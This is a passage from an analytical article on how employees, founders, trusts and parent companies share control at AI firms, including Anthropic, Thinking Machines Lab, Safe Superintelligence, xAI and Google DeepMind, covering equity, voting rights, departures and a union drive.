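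Employees could threaten to resign even without Class E shares. Those who left would give up their unvested equity, which few companies could replace. The unvested options alone were worth $48.1 billion in June, nearly twice the $25 billion that Microsoft expected to spend on hiring all of OpenAI's staff in 2023. Google and Amazon are two of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so they might want to hire the staff rather than lose them to a competitor. But employees who moved would also need a legal right to use Anthropic's models, like the right Microsoft had to use OpenAI's.

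Anthropic's board would have more money to retain staff than OpenAI's directors had. The company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares. It could not spend all of that money on staff, because about $70.7 billion of commitments fall due in the year from 30 September. Still, the directors could promise bonuses or faster vesting without first asking an outside investor.

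They might find it harder to replace the founders, because the other six include the president and the people in charge of computing, science and the design of the models. If five founders left and gave up their places in the founders' company, the 90-day period would begin, and the Class F and Class E shares would eventually disappear. Employees who resigned would probably lose their Class E votes even sooner, since those shares are for employees. A walkout could force the board to give in within days, but if it failed, the founders and staff would have lost much of their formal power.

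The rules do not determine what happens if the trustees stand by the dismissal while most of the staff refuse to work for a new chief executive. The trust would still control a majority of the board, but the board cannot make anyone stay. OpenAI's directors had the same weakness in 2023, although at Anthropic more people would have to choose a side before the dispute ended.

### Whose side Class E strengthens

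Anthropic may have designed Class E to give more votes to employees who have less to gain from a high share price. An employee who has pledged much of her stock to charity loses less of her own money when the price falls, and she has more Class E votes than a colleague who has pledged nothing. She would therefore be voting less out of self-interest than the OpenAI employees who signed the staff letter without giving up any equity. But she may still want a high share price for the sake of the charities she supports. If she could cancel her pledge after voting, her Class E votes would be much weaker evidence that she had given anything up.

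The pledging rules also favour people who joined early. An early employee with a million shares might pledge half, the most that Anthropic would match, and receive votes for 500,000 shares, while a recent recruit with 10,000 shares might pledge a quarter and receive votes for 2,500. The early employee owns 100 times as many shares but has 200 times as many votes. Many early employees have worked with the founders for years, and some probably joined because they agreed with them about AI and charity. In a dispute over Amodei's dismissal, they would probably take his side.

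Class E would limit the founders' power if they could otherwise overrule the trust alone, because they would need the employees' agreement. But if nobody could otherwise overrule the trust, Class E would give the founders a way to do it. The older supermajority rule suggests that the trust's powers were never fully secure, so Class E may have mattered more for investors, who could lose influence to employees.

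The employees' votes would help the trust most if the founders wanted to weaken it for commercial reasons. For example, the trust's directors might block a profitable product they consider too dangerous, and the founders might respond by trying to take away the trust's power to elect directors. Staff who had tested the product could judge the danger for themselves, and might protect the trust by refusing their consent.

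Class E would do much less to protect the trust in a dispute about a founder's honesty. Employees might know little about what had happened, and many would report to one of the other founders. Voting against the founders could harm an employee's career even if she lost no shares. A secret ballot would help, but it would not remove the influence of early employees who held most of the votes.

The expiry rule suggests that Anthropic created Class E mainly to support or limit the founders' power. If the company had wanted employees to have a permanent say, it could have let their votes continue after the founders left. The votes may exist to help the founders overrule the trust, or to stop them from doing so alone, and neither purpose remains once the Class F share is gone.

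## Staff power where founders or a parent company hold control

After signing OpenAI's staff letter, Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Neither AI company has announced anything like OpenAI's nonprofit board or Anthropic's trust. Elon Musk controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, and Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Employees at these four companies can protest or resign, but they have no independent board to win over, and the founder or parent company decides whether to give in.

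### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in late 2024 and took 20 colleagues with her, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that when she raised her first $2 billion for the company, the proposed terms gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. With four other directors, she would have five of nine votes, and she would keep her majority if more directors joined because her vote would grow with the board. She could block any attempt to sell the company or fire an executive, including herself.

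The Thinking Machines founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 times the votes of standard shares, according to Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025). If all other shares had one vote each, founders who owned 1 per cent of the company would outvote everyone else by 100 to 99. The company declined to comment on the terms. The investor Nnamdi Okike told Fortune that a founder who wins every board vote "invalidates the core function of the board", and he expected few investors to agree to such a deal.

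Thinking Machines has published nothing about its employees' equity. The company is private, so employees would need a tender offer or a public listing to sell their shares for cash.

The test of staff power came in January 2026, when Murati announced at a company-wide meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that her reasons were poor performance and talking to competitors. In public, she wrote only that the company had parted ways with him. Two researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message during the meeting.

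OpenAI soon hired all three. Its executive Fidji Simo wrote that this had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026), so the recruitment had probably begun before the firing. Two other employees left the next day. Four of the five who left that week joined OpenAI.

Murati did not have to negotiate with any of them. She named a new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, when she announced Zoph's departure. The people who left had an alternative as good as the one Microsoft gave OpenAI's staff in 2023. But most of their colleagues stayed, and no other director could have outvoted Murati to bring Zoph back.

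The departures may still have cost Murati money. Thinking Machines had been seeking investment at a valuation of $50 billion, and The Decoder reported that some investors were "rattled". By November the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to Стаценко (2026), *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. A third of the team had left by then, some of them for Meta.

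The valuation Thinking Machines was seeking fell from $50 billion to $40 billion between January and November, but $40 billion was still more than three times the $12 billion valuation that *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gave in January. If investors agreed to $40 billion, an engineer who had stayed with $1 million of shares at the $12 billion valuation would have about $3.3 million, before dilution. Those who remained therefore had less reason to follow departing colleagues than OpenAI's employees had in November 2023, when they feared that their equity would collapse if their colleagues left.

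Not everyone who left was unhappy with Murati. Ramesh (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* that Weng, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI in July after months of severe illness. At least four of the six original co-founders had then left.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor and former Apple executive, and Daniel Levy, who had worked at OpenAI. The company does not plan to sell anything until it has built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It has not disclosed who sits on its board, how it divides voting rights or what equity its employees hold, so it is unclear whether anyone could dismiss Sutskever.

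Investors valued Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had a few dozen employees. An employee with a 0.1 per cent stake would have had $32 million on paper. The company had no product or revenue, so its valuation depended almost entirely on confidence in Sutskever and his research. His employees therefore had at least as much reason to keep him as OpenAI's staff had to keep Sam Altman.

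Meta tried to buy the company that spring, but the offer failed because Sutskever did not want to sell. Gross left for Meta at the end of June, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. That November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Gross had, in a sense, said yes to Meta's offer, and had been the only person to leave for Meta. A sale could have let every employee with equity cash out, but it is not public whether any of them argued for one.

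Gross's departure is therefore weak evidence about staff power. One founder accepted an offer that the other had refused, and the rest of the staff may have stayed because they believed in the research, expected the shares to rise in value, or because Meta had not offered them enough.

### xAI and the merger with SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven other people, mostly researchers from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC later reported that it had given up that status by May 2024. Musk controlled the company throughout.

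As at OpenAI, employees owned equity in a private company and depended on organised sales to cash out. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported a $300 million share sale, at a valuation of $113 billion, that would let staff sell some of their holdings.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, so an engineer with 10,000 xAI shares, worth about $755,000 at the deal price, would have received 1,433 SpaceX shares. The merger agreement, filed as Exhibit 2.1 to SpaceX's registration statement, has a separate section for equity awards. In mergers like this, unvested awards usually become awards in the buyer's shares and keep their original vesting dates.

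After SpaceX's stock market listing, these employees could sell their shares publicly once any lock-up ended, without waiting for Musk to approve a tender offer. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) offered Class A shares to the public. Musk's Class B shares have ten votes each, and nobody can remove him as chief executive or chairman without his consent, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Open MIC's *Investor Brief*. Open MIC campaigns against such share structures, but here it is relaying what SpaceX told investors.

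The co-founders began leaving before the merger. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their exits within about a week of the merger, and by then half of the twelve original founders had gone. According to press reports, the last of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by the end of March.

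That is a greater loss of senior people than OpenAI faced in November 2023, when most of its leaders only threatened to leave. But xAI's co-founders left over almost two years, for different reasons, and made no joint public demand. Musk said in February that he had parted with some people while reorganising the company, and in March that xAI had not been built right the first time and was being rebuilt from its foundations. A founder who wants to rebuild a company may welcome some resignations.

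### Google DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board to oversee its use. They then spent years seeking more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control the most powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind and paid for its research.

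Alphabet can replace DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whatever his staff think. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's employees receive stock units that become Alphabet Class C shares as they vest. These shares have no vote, but employees can sell them on the stock market except when insider trading rules prevent it.

Google's employees once forced the company to change its policy on military work. In 2018, several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

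In May 2024, nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. Time reported in August that they also wanted DeepMind to investigate whether militaries were using its models through Google's cloud business, cut off any that were, and create a body to prevent such use in future. By then, they had received no meaningful response. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after Project Maven.

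### The London union drive

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. On 5 May, the Communication Workers Union announced that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with it. Fortune (2026) noted that only union members had voted. A year earlier, the Financial Times had reported that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the union. If 300 members had taken part, 98 per cent would be 294 people, under a third of the roughly 1,000 employees the union hoped to represent. At OpenAI, 97 per cent of all employees signed the 2023 letter.

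The organisers want Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), an anonymous employee said that leaders had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures. The employee also said that staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Google's Gemini models.

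Staff who strike keep their jobs and unvested shares, so they don't need a rival company willing to hire them all, which OpenAI's staff needed when they threatened to resign in 2023. British law protects people from dismissal for taking part in a properly organised strike. The advantage of striking over resigning is greater at DeepMind than in California, because some of DeepMind's British employment contracts reportedly bar researchers from working for a competitor for up to a year after they leave.

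Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily in May but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise them, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The CWU and another union, Unite, applied on 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting. A CWU official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith from the start.

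The same month, Google let another union, Prospect, hold meetings with about 7,000 of its British employees, but UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees* reports that the agreement does not cover DeepMind.

On 1 December DeepMind's staff had still not voted. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 people, where WIRED reported 1,000, and that it would win if more people voted yes than no. If 700 of the 1,200 voted, 351 yes votes would be enough.

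Union recognition might not give DeepMind's staff what they want most, a say over which contracts the company accepts. DeepMind argues that a recognised union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over contracts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) describes British law as limiting unions to matters like working conditions. A right to refuse certain projects could arguably count as a working condition, since it concerns what an employee has to do each day. A ban on military contracts would be much harder to present that way. Even if Google never had to discuss the contracts, it would still have to deal with a union that could ballot its members on a strike.

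Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had helped to organise the union drive, has already won a smaller concession by resigning in October over DeepMind's military work. She had joined a demonstration outside the office in February, and had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract. She concluded that petitions were not enough. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes an interview in which she said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

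Liguori also published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to change that clause, including for people who have already signed it. Steinhorn's article relies mostly on Liguori and two anonymous organisers, so it may overstate their influence. If the account is right, Google gave way on a clause that had become embarrassing and would be easy to drop, but kept the contracts that Liguori had resigned over.

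### Whether shares in a parent loosen the tie to a leader

An employee of an independent AI company may own shares only in that company, while an employee of DeepMind or xAI owns part of a much larger business. If half the value of each laboratory disappeared and the rest of the parent companies' value were unaffected, an engineer with $1 million of shares would lose $500,000 at the independent company and less at DeepMind or xAI.

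| What she owns | Laboratory's share of the company's value | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in an independent laboratory | 100% | $500,000 |
| SpaceX shares, at the merger valuation | 20% | $100,000 |
| Alphabet shares, if DeepMind made up a tenth of the value | 10% (invented for the example) | $50,000 |

Alphabet's real exposure could be greater, because investors may see trouble in its AI work as a threat to its search business. In February 2023, after Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement, Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 per cent in a day. A fall of that size would cost the third engineer about $80,000, still far less than the first would lose.

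If Alphabet dismissed Hassabis, DeepMind's staff would therefore have much less money at stake than OpenAI's staff had when their board dismissed Altman. They might still defend Hassabis out of loyalty or fear for their projects. By contrast, xAI's employees kept a financial tie to Musk after the merger with SpaceX, because he runs the parent company too. If investors value SpaceX partly because he leads it, removing him could reduce the value of the employees' shares even if xAI itself did well.

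Weaker financial ties do not seem to have made DeepMind's staff rebellious. About 95 per cent did not sign the 2024 letter, although a successful protest would probably have barely moved Alphabet's share price. Some may have agreed with the contracts. Others may have feared for their jobs, since Google fired 28 employees that year over protests against its cloud contract with Israel. Staff also had unvested shares to lose. Steinhorn partly attributes weak unions in technology to high pay and stock options, and cites American figures in which 3.7 per cent of computing and mathematical workers belong to a union, compared with 10 per cent in other industries.

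Shares in a parent company also make it harder to organise a revolt like the one at OpenAI, where employees shared a fear of financial collapse. A DeepMind engineer who dislikes a military contract does not face a financial emergency alongside a colleague who works on weather forecasts and has never thought about the contract.

### Whether the founders were responding to November 2023

Most of these arrangements are too old to be a response to Altman's dismissal. Google ended DeepMind's bid for independence in 2021, and Musk founded xAI eight months before the dismissal. He has controlled most of SpaceX's votes since long before it bought xAI. At Tesla, by contrast, he wrote in January 2024 that he wanted about 25 per cent of the votes before building the company into a leader in AI, enough to influence decisions but not to stop others from overruling him.

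Sutskever and Murati designed their companies after the crisis at OpenAI. When Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence, he and his co-founders wrote that its business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. They may have learned this from OpenAI, where investors and a pending share sale had added to the pressure on the board, but they did not mention November 2023 or explain how anyone could remove a chief executive.

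If Altman had held the voting rights that Murati reportedly has, OpenAI's board could not have outvoted him in 2023. The board had six members, so he would have had six votes and the other five directors one each. The four who dismissed him would have lost even if Brockman had joined them.

Murati has not publicly described her voting rights as a response to that week at OpenAI. In *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg, she said OpenAI would quite likely have imploded if she had not acted. She added that, in hindsight, she would have spent more time finding out how the board planned to manage the transition, because it had no plan. She also said that governance "should not hinge on one person" and that even well-intentioned people make mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with her holding a board vote that nobody can defeat. The lesson she linked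 to her own company was openness, and she said it shared more of its knowledge and tools partly so that more people could take part in decisions about AI.

Competition among investors explains her control at least as well. Palazzolo reported in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that venture capital firms were making unusual concessions to persuade former OpenAI and Anthropic executives to take their money.
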